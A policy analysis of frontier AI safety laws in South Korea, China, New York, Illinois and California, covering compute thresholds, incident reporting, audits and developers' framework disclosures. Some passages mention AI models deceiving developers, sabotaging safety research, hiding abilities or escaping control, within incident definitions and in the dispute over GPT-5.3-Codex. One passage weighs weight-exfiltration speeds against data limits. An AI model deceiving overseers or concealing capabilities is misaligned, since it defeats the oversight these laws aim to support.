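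South Korea and China have both made companies answerable to a ministry or regulator. South Korea's safety duty depends on how much computing went into a model, while China's depends on whether a company offers a service to the public.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of its provisions promote the AI industry. The rest regulate AI in three ways. Companies must tell users that a product runs on generative AI and label its output. They have further duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in listed areas such as medical devices, hiring and nuclear facilities. Article 32 imposes safety duties for what Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls "high-performance AI". Park traces Article 32 partly to California's vetoed SB 1047. According to Stimson Center's *South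 Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a system can be both high-impact and high-performance, in which case it must meet both sets of requirements.

The Act left the compute threshold to an enforcement decree, which sets three criteria for the safety duties:

- The system's cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its level of risk could have broad and significant effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

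A system has to meet all three criteria. The first resembles the threshold in California's SB 53, but the Korean decree applies to any kind of AI system, not only general-purpose models. The other two require judgement, and a company can only guess whether the ministry will consider the risk broad enough.

### Safety duties and the results sent to the ministry

Article 32 requires a company with a qualifying system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety accidents. The company must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, who decides how companies must carry out these duties and what they must file.

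Korea's AI Safety Institute was responsible for the detailed guideline. Park calls its requirements rigorous but also broad and ambiguous, and he wants the ministry to make them more predictable. He also takes part in this debate as a member of the presidential council that has told the ministry to simplify reporting and amend the Act.

Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that officials called these the world's first legal safety obligations for frontier AI. This claim is doubtful because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied to new models since August 2025. The Korean article also requires much less than the European rules. It does not require publication or outside evaluation, sets no deadline for reporting an individual accident, and does not mention the protection of model weights. If thieves copied a model's weights, the article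 would require the company to have a system for responding but would set no deadline for telling the ministry.

### Whether any model meets the criteria

Two days before the Act took effect, the ministry's head of AI policy, Kim Kyung-man, said that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria for high-performance AI. He described the duty as a precaution for much more powerful future systems, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026). The ministry estimated that the Act as a whole covered about 1,800 of the country's 2,500 AI companies, according to SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"*.

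Kim's statement is hard to reconcile with outside estimates of training compute. Park cites Epoch AI's figures of 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. He calls such figures speculative, but the two models would fall below the threshold only if Epoch had overestimated Grok 4's compute fivefold and GPT-4.5's almost fourfold. No Korean model had reached the threshold.

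The ministry may have rejected the estimates or decided that these models failed one of the other two criteria. If they failed one, it must have been the criterion of broad and significant risk, since the leading models of 2025 surely used state-of-the-art technology. If the ministry interprets that criterion so strictly, the compute threshold matters much less than it appears to. No later public finding that a model meets all three criteria is known, although developers have kept training larger models.

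Park also objects, as Ansari did to the European and American thresholds, that the Korean one ignores computing done after training.

### Foreign companies, fines and the grace period

The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. A foreign AI company must appoint a representative in Korea, in writing, and report the appointment to the ministry if it meets any one of these conditions:

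- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $670 million) in the previous year
- AI revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.7 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million users in Korea during the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine under the Act

A foreign company's representative deals with the government on its behalf, according to the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The conditions for needing a representative do not depend on compute, so a foreign company with a popular chatbot may need one even if Article 32 does not cover its model.

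The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of California's maximum penalty per violation. Under Article 43, the government can directly fine a foreign company that fails to appoint a representative. A company that neglects its safety duties faces a fine only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem or suspend the activity. A suspension order would cost a company that can afford to train a frontier model far more than the fine.

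The Act's duties already apply, but the ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it will investigate and fine companies only in serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. The grace period could end in January 2027, and companies may still not know by then what the Act requires of them. In November 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported criticism that it was unclear which companies had which duties. Critics also said that the procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims were inadequate when an AI system causes an accident by acting on its own.

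### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots, regardless of how much computing power was used to build them. The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI but do not offer it to the public in mainland China.

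Since 1 November 2025, a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been the main reference for the assessment. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) translates it in full. The standard lists 31 risks in the training data and the model's answers. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting subversion of the state or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

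A company first checks its training data. It samples each source before and after collecting from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It also checks the data as a whole. People examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

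The company then tests the model with three sets of questions:

| Set | Minimum size | Minimum number tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

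The last set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics. Companies are expected to update all three sets at least once a month.

The pass mark of 90% applies to the answers as a whole, not to each risk. The first set has to include only 50 questions on each political risk. If it has 2,000 questions, a model could fail every question about inciting separatism, answer everything else acceptably and still score about 97.5%. The standard is therefore better at measuring average behaviour across many topics than at detecting a serious failure on one of them.

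### Who reviews the assessment and what the public learns

The company builds its own question sets and carries out the assessment, or has a third party do so. It files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which reviews the application and passes it to the national office. Unlike a provider in the EU, the company cannot launch its service until this process is complete.

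The "T" in the standard's number means that it is formally a recommendation, and its appendix on test methods is only "for reference". But a company that needs the CAC's acceptance to launch has a strong reason to follow the standard. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. This concern seems most justified for updates, because the standard calls for companies to repeat the assessment internally after important changes.

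The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the filing (302 by the end of 2024), but not their test scores. Under the standard, a company offering a chatbot must state on its website who the service is suitable for and what it should be used for. It must also tell users about the service's limitations and the personal information it collects, and summarize the models and algorithms behind it. A company that sells access through an API puts this information in the technical documentation.

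The standard's security requirements include regular audits of the software used in development, checks for backdoors in the model, and separation of the computers used for training from those that serve customers. These measures would make some thefts harder, but the standard does not specifically require protecting model weights or reporting their theft.

### Cybersecurity incidents and the amended Cybersecurity Law

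China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents partly fill this gap. The CAC's national reporting measures, also in force since 1 November 2025, cover network operators of all kinds and set much shorter deadlines than the AI laws described so far:

| Who reports | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour |
| Central government bodies | 2 hours |
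| Other network operators | 4 hours |

An ordinary AI company must report an incident to the provincial CAC office within four hours. If it does not yet know the cause, it can report the basic facts first and add the rest later. It must send a final report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

The duty to report an incident starts at the second-lowest of four severity levels. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than 1 million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). A frontier model costs far more than that to train, but a company whose model weights are copied still has the originals and could argue that it suffered no direct loss. The rules therefore do not guarantee that stolen weights will be reported.

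China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article creates no new reporting duty specific to AI developers. The amendments also raised the general penalties for poor cybersecurity, to as much as 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) when the consequences are especially serious.

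China has so far issued no binding rules on frontier risks such as loss of control. Park's 2026 account lists Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI services and content labels, all aimed at particular applications. He thinks a general AI law is unlikely. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and AI help with weapons of mass destruction, but it is voluntary for companies.

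### What each trigger would miss

South Korea's safety duties would not apply to a small model, trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, that turned out to be very good at finding software flaws. A company that offered the model as a public chatbot in China would have to file there, but the standard has no test for hacking ability. Assessors might catch the model answering a question with illegal instructions without learning how well it could attack a real network.

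China's filing duty would not apply to a company that trains a very large model and uses it only for its own research, even if the model were the most capable in the country. South Korea's compute threshold seems better suited to this case because it does not depend on release. However, the Act defines an AI developer as someone who develops *and provides* AI, so a laboratory with no products could argue that it is not covered. A laboratory that already sells other AI systems would find that argument harder to make.

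The Chinese trigger is easier to enforce, because a regulator can see that a chatbot is available and check whether it is on the list. The Korean ministry has to rely on developers' own figures or outside estimates like Epoch's to know who has crossed its threshold. But the Chinese system focuses mainly on what a model might tell the public. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. South Korea's law is aimed more directly at dangerous capabilities, but the ministry said in January 2026 that it did not yet apply to any model.

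## New York, Illinois and California's audit laws, December 2025 to November 2026

New York and Illinois followed California with frontier AI laws that take most of their definitions from California's SB 53. New York added a register of large developers, a shorter deadline for incident reports and an office that can write further rules. Illinois added a requirement for an annual outside audit, the first in US law according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

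### New York's two versions of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing with lawmakers to change much of it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The December version of the RAISE Act was closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Frontier models included those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and smaller models distilled from a frontier model at a cost above $5 million. Before releasing a model in New York, the developer had to test whether it created an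 "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage. The Act prohibited the release of models that created such a risk. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* adds that developers had to keep their safety protocols for as long as the model was in use plus five years.

The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced all of this with a new Article 44-B, which has no ban on release and no cost test. Like SB 53, the new article covers any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves the heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework covering the same ten subjects as in California.

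The amendment removed two useful provisions. One was the distillation rule, so a small model that has learned most of a frontier model's abilities now falls outside the law unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The other required protocols specific enough for a reader to tell easily whether the company had followed them. Under the amended law, a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which is a little stricter than California's wording but leaves more room for vague promises than the original did.

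The biggest loss was in incident reporting. National Law Review lists theft, accidental release and escape of model weights among the reportable incidents in the December version, along with critical failures of a developer's controls. Developers had to report these events if they showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The amended law replaced this list with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, so a developer has to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

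Other changes broadened the law. The amended law counts a risk as catastrophic if it threatens more than 50 people, half the earlier figure, and it requires basic transparency reports and incident reports from frontier developers with little revenue.

### Registration and the new office

New York, unlike California, will have a list of the companies its law covers, because a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or any other reported information changes materially.

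The statement names the company, its offices in New York and three people who can answer the state's questions. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, so it will usually have much less to disclose. The law itself does not require developers to report the number of models or their training compute, but the state can add questions to the form.

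New York opened its registration portal in November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported that large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. The state can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or failing to correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for any of these developers. The state may also take other enforcement action, but a spokesperson declined to say what that would involve.

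The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the register. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers share the cost of administering the Act. In September 2026 Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was DIGIT's first full-time employee, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although other department staff were already working on the law.

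DIGIT's most important power may be rulemaking. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53, but DIGIT can consider new reporting or publication requirements, including ones that cover information gathered after an incident or that make companies send it their frameworks. It could use this power to restore some of what the legislature removed, for example by asking about thefts of model weights that caused no injuries. A developer would probably object that an office cannot use rulemaking to reverse a statutory definition. A question on the registration form would be easier to defend than a new reporting deadline.

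### Incident reports, secrecy and penalties in New York

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A company that learned of a reportable incident on 1 June would have until 4 June to report it in New York and until 16 June in California.

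Large developers must also send quarterly summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can ask for another schedule, but DIGIT must agree, which settles a question that SB 53 left open. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the department's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

The state's public-records law does not apply to these filings. However, the exemption for the internal-use summaries refers to section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but DIGIT would have to argue the point if a journalist asked for the summaries. The public will receive anonymised information about incidents in an annual report starting in 2028.

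Like California, New York can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own incident rules, but it adds the condition that the developer must send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when filing it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Counsel Stack's *§ 1422 — Violations* (2026) shows that the December version allowed up to $10 million for a first violation; the limit for later ones was $30 million. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers. The amended article has no section on whistleblowers, though employees may have protection under other laws.

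On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act. Her office has also encouraged employees of AI companies to submit complaints, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, which would turn the $1 million and $3 million penalty limits into daily limits. A company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could face $30 million in penalties for a first violation. The bill would also require annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research carried out by AI. It would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, even one with no revenue. It was still a proposal in November 2026.

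### Illinois's annual audit, step by step

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. The engrossed bill, an official version printed before final passage, gives the most detailed account of the audit (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). National Law Review's (2026) summary of the signed act matches it on the main points.

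From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor each year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to hire one. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

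**Examining the evidence.** The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including full versions of documents the company published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Such rules are understandable for a document describing how to reach model weights, but they make it harder for the auditor to recheck details before signing the report.

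**Judging compliance.** The engrossed bill limits the audit to Section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal use and the ban on false statements. The audit does not extend to the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers. The auditor must decide whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

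In the report, the auditor must explain the methods used and the kind of information reviewed, and list the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency. The company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

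Under the engrossed wording, officials who ask to see the report also receive it "with redactions". A public-records exemption covers unredacted copies in the state's possession, which suggests the drafters expected officials to hold some, but the bill gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted copy. The Attorney General may therefore need an investigation to read the passages about weak security, which a company has the best grounds to redact.

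The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could hire an auditor in January 2028 and publish nothing until well into 2029, although it would have to hire an auditor again for the second year.

The audit's main limit is that the auditor checks whether the company kept promises it wrote itself. A developer with a modest framework could pass easily, while one with a more ambitious framework might have several deviations to explain. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. This is accurate for the company's conduct but less so for the danger of its models, because nobody has to repeat the company's tests or decide whether its risks are acceptable.

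The audit could still partly fill the gap on stolen weights. A theft that injures nobody is not a critical safety incident in Illinois either, but if it happened because the company ignored its own security rules, the auditor should find and describe that violation.

### The other duties in Illinois

The framework requirement also begins on 1 January 2028, two years after SB 53 took effect. Registration begins a year earlier, with annual renewal and the same $1,000 daily fine as in New York. The engrossed bill gives no separate starting date for incident reports or transparency reports, so those duties appear to begin when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident to both the state agency and the Attorney General.

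A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include failing to have an audit and failing to comply with the developer's own framework. An audit report that describes a serious deviation could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit by the Attorney General, so a company has a reason to care how the auditor words it.

In California and New York, a federal standard can replace only the incident rules. The engrossed Illinois bill would let a federal standard replace the whole Act, but only if that standard required audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A federal law based on self-reporting would not qualify, though Congress could still preempt the state law directly.

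### California's two measures on auditors

In September 2026 California addressed the auditors themselves with Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405). As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct by auditors. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and would have given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits.

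Certification was voluntary in that design, and neither bill as introduced required frontier developers to hire an auditor. The approach depends on companies wanting a certificate enough to accept scrutiny. They are most likely to want one if courts, insurers or large customers give weight to it.

### How far the three state laws conflict

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
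|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California |
| Incident definition | Harm from a catastrophic risk; weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | The same | The same |
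| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to people | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Outside audit | Not required by SB 53 | Not required | Annual, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

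*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026) says the Illinois act adds to an emerging patchwork of state laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) instead emphasises that all three states use the same core template, and Crowell & Moring calls the result a de facto national standard.

The texts support the second view. The three laws define a frontier model, a large developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in nearly the same words, and none prohibits anything that another requires. A company could write one framework to New York's slightly stricter wording and publish it for all three states. If it reported every incident within 72 hours, it would meet all three deadlines, and it could send the same description to all four offices.

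*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for AEI, also describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Although AEI usually favours light regulation, the paper calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

The remaining complaint is about duplication and the future. A large developer must register twice, pay two sets of fees and send its internal-use summaries to three states. The three states' attorneys general may interpret the same sentence differently, and each could seek a penalty for the same false statement. These burdens are small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

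Developers' compliance work would grow if more states passed similar laws, since even identical laws would bring more registrations and more officials to answer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on safety frameworks in state bills, including ones in Michigan and Massachusetts. The laws could also diverge, because DIGIT can add requirements and RAISE Act 2.0 would change both who is covered and what they must do. Illinois prevented a further layer of rules by barring its cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

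### Sharing reports between states

A state without its own frontier law may never see incident reports about models used there. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan argues that the internal-use summaries would be particularly valuable to share because some of the most serious risks may arise inside a company before a model reaches the public.

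New York is the natural state to begin sharing reports with other states. DIGIT is part of a financial regulator, and the RAISE Act lets it send incident reports and internal-use summaries at its discretion to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include agencies in other states. California's law and the engrossed Illinois bill seem to allow sharing only with the federal government and bodies of their own state, so New York might be able to send reports to both states but not receive theirs.

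The main difficulty in sharing reports with other states is keeping them confidential. New York exempts a report it shares from its own public-records law, but it cannot change the law of the state that receives it. If that state had no similar exemption, its residents could request the report. DIGIT could ask for a confidentiality agreement first, or share only summaries. Each additional agency with a copy would also give hackers another place to steal it from.

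Because the three definitions match, officials could read another state's reports without translating the terms, and could compare what a company had told each state. But none of the three laws requires a company to report a theft of weights that causes no injuries, so such a theft would be missing from all three states' files even if they shared reports.

### Whether an auditor paid by the developer can be independent

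Illinois forbids shared financial interests and payment by result, which removes the most obvious threats to an auditor's independence. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. In 2024 the Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed its reporting thresholds, one of which was the same 10^26 operations. An auditor that specialises in frontier models may therefore have only about a dozen possible clients, and would know without being threatened that it could lose a large share of its income after one harsh report.

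The engrossed bill does little about that pressure. It does not require the state to approve auditors or companies to change them after a few years. It also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could earn consulting fees from the company it audits.

Financial auditing offers a partial defence of the arrangement, since companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts and investors still find audited accounts more useful than unaudited ones. An auditor's signature is worth little once clients and investors stop trusting it. In Illinois the report is public, so after a scandal readers could see which auditor had missed the problem. But financial auditors work to detailed standards, and public regulators can discipline them. SB 315 refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field where the methods are still new. An auditor under commercial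 pressure has more room to be lenient when nobody has agreed what a thorough audit involves.

One remedy is to have developers pay for audits without choosing the auditor. New York already requires developers to contribute to the costs of its regulator, DIGIT, whatever it finds. A state could fund audits through the same kind of levy and assign the auditors itself. Some federal proposals would instead have the government license auditors, which would set a minimum standard but could still let the company choose its own.

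New York has also created a public alternative. On 10 November 2026, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute, and a developer that dislikes their findings cannot replace them. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital.

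According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the Binghamton researchers' centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models. Illinois auditors will be able to read internal records that the Binghamton researchers cannot demand, but they will depend on the developers they audit for future contracts. If New York adopts the audits in RAISE Act 2.0, it could avoid both problems by choosing the auditors itself and giving them the access Illinois provides.

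## What the first disclosures under California's law showed, January to November 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before the New York and Illinois laws, so it is the only one of the three with a record to judge. By November that record included new and revised safety frameworks, reports on new models, and a public allegation that OpenAI had broken the law. Developers' filings with the state are confidential.

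### What developers published

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and said it would use it to comply with SB 53. It said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go further than the law. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. OpenAI also uses this framework as the public summary required by the EU code, and keeps its earlier Preparedness Framework in use as a separate policy.

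*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind revised theirs between February and April 2026. xAI issued a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" two days before SB 53 took effect and revised it in June. The latest versions from Amazon and Nvidia date from February 2025. Both companies easily pass the revenue test, but the law covers them only if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Because California keeps no register of covered developers, outsiders cannot be sure whether a company is late or exempt.

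Developers mostly report on new models in system cards, as they did before the law. OpenAI published one in February with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Charnock and colleagues cite 2026 releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and describe reporting scores on two tests of AI engineering, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, as standard practice for such releases.

### How two companies describe their protection of model weights

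OpenAI writes in its framework that it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit and monitors them continuously. It controls access through multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. It also cites four international security standards and SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside accountants check whether a company's controls worked over a period of months.

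The passage Zhu quotes from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework is mostly about testing. Anthropic writes that it regularly tests its security controls and has outsiders review them. It lists penetration tests, channels for reporting flaws, third-party risk assessments and incident-response drills.

These passages describe the kinds of protection the companies use, but not how well those protections work. Encryption in storage and in transit does not protect weights while chips are using them. Neither passage gives the number of people who can reach the weights, the attackers the company expects to stop, or the result of any test.

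Anthropic had been more specific in voluntary documents. In a May 2025 report on its stronger security standard, it listed limits on outgoing data, two-person authorisation and controls on the software on employees' computers. Limits on outgoing data can slow a theft because model weights are so large. At two bytes per parameter, a 1-trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. Outsiders need to know the limit to judge this defence, but a thief could use it to plan a theft slow enough to go unnoticed.

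Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had also described the security audits the company expected, including checks on a sample of its controls and attacks by renowned outside experts. Anthropic removed this passage in February 2026, along with a commitment to delete model weights in certain security situations. The closest replacement Zhu found for the audit passage was a general statement about testing in the compliance framework, so Anthropic's legally binding document is less specific about audits than its earlier voluntary one.

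### Scores for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) provides a baseline from the month before SB 53 took effect. It scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their models, and their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and training compute determines whether SB 53 applies to them.

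Some of the fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, and it added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Scores also varied widely by business model. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

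The index measures openness rather than safety, so a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous model, while a careful company that published little would score badly. The index suggests that voluntary disclosure is fragile, and Stanford HAI attributes the differences in scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

Anthropic predicted in December 2025 that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments. Zhu's study, an early check on this prediction, traces 710 commitments through 12 revisions of companies' frameworks. For eight of these revisions, the company published some account of its changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only that account would learn of the change and its direction.

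| Changes to frameworks | Not clearly announced | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|
| All material changes | 64% | 30% |
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 70% | 33% |
| Commitments strengthened | 52% | 30% |
| Revisions before 2026 | 60% | 23% |
| Revisions in 2026 | 67% | 35% |

The middle column includes the changes in the last column, plus those where the company mentioned the general subject without making the change clear. Companies failed to mention weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often, but they were less likely to make the change clear when it weakened a commitment. Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them.

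Companies were no more open about their changes after SB 53 took effect, though eight revisions are too few to isolate the law's influence. One revision suggests that a legal minimum can replace a stricter voluntary promise. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every 12 months, calling this "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code both require yearly reviews.

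Zhu found no explanation from xAI for any of its four revisions. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the June 2026 revision. One replaced a numerical limit on a model's dishonesty in a test with a general statement that xAI applies acceptance criteria to each risk. If this document is xAI's framework under SB 53, the missing explanation could violate the law's requirement to justify material modifications within 30 days. However, Zhu does not accuse xAI of a violation, and the statute does not define a material modification.

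The March 2026 entry in the changelog of Anthropic's compliance framework lists revised risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The entry does not show whether any tier became stricter, and readers cannot compare the versions because Anthropic had removed the three earlier ones from its portal by the time Zhu collected the documents. Zhu would require companies to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would also meet this requirement, and Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its voluntary policy.

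The study's percentages are approximate. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models judged whether companies had announced their changes, their agreement with the final codes was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The study measures openness rather than safety, and it did not score the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote specifically for SB 53. No known published study has assessed every covered developer's compliance with the law.

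### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

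OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI's proxy tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure it.

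Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. This argument is strong because OpenAI could have amended the wording without asking the state.

A court would have to decide what the framework meant and whether the model had the disputed ability. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect what OpenAI said about its compliance, but it would not necessarily excuse a failure to follow the framework, which is a separate duty.

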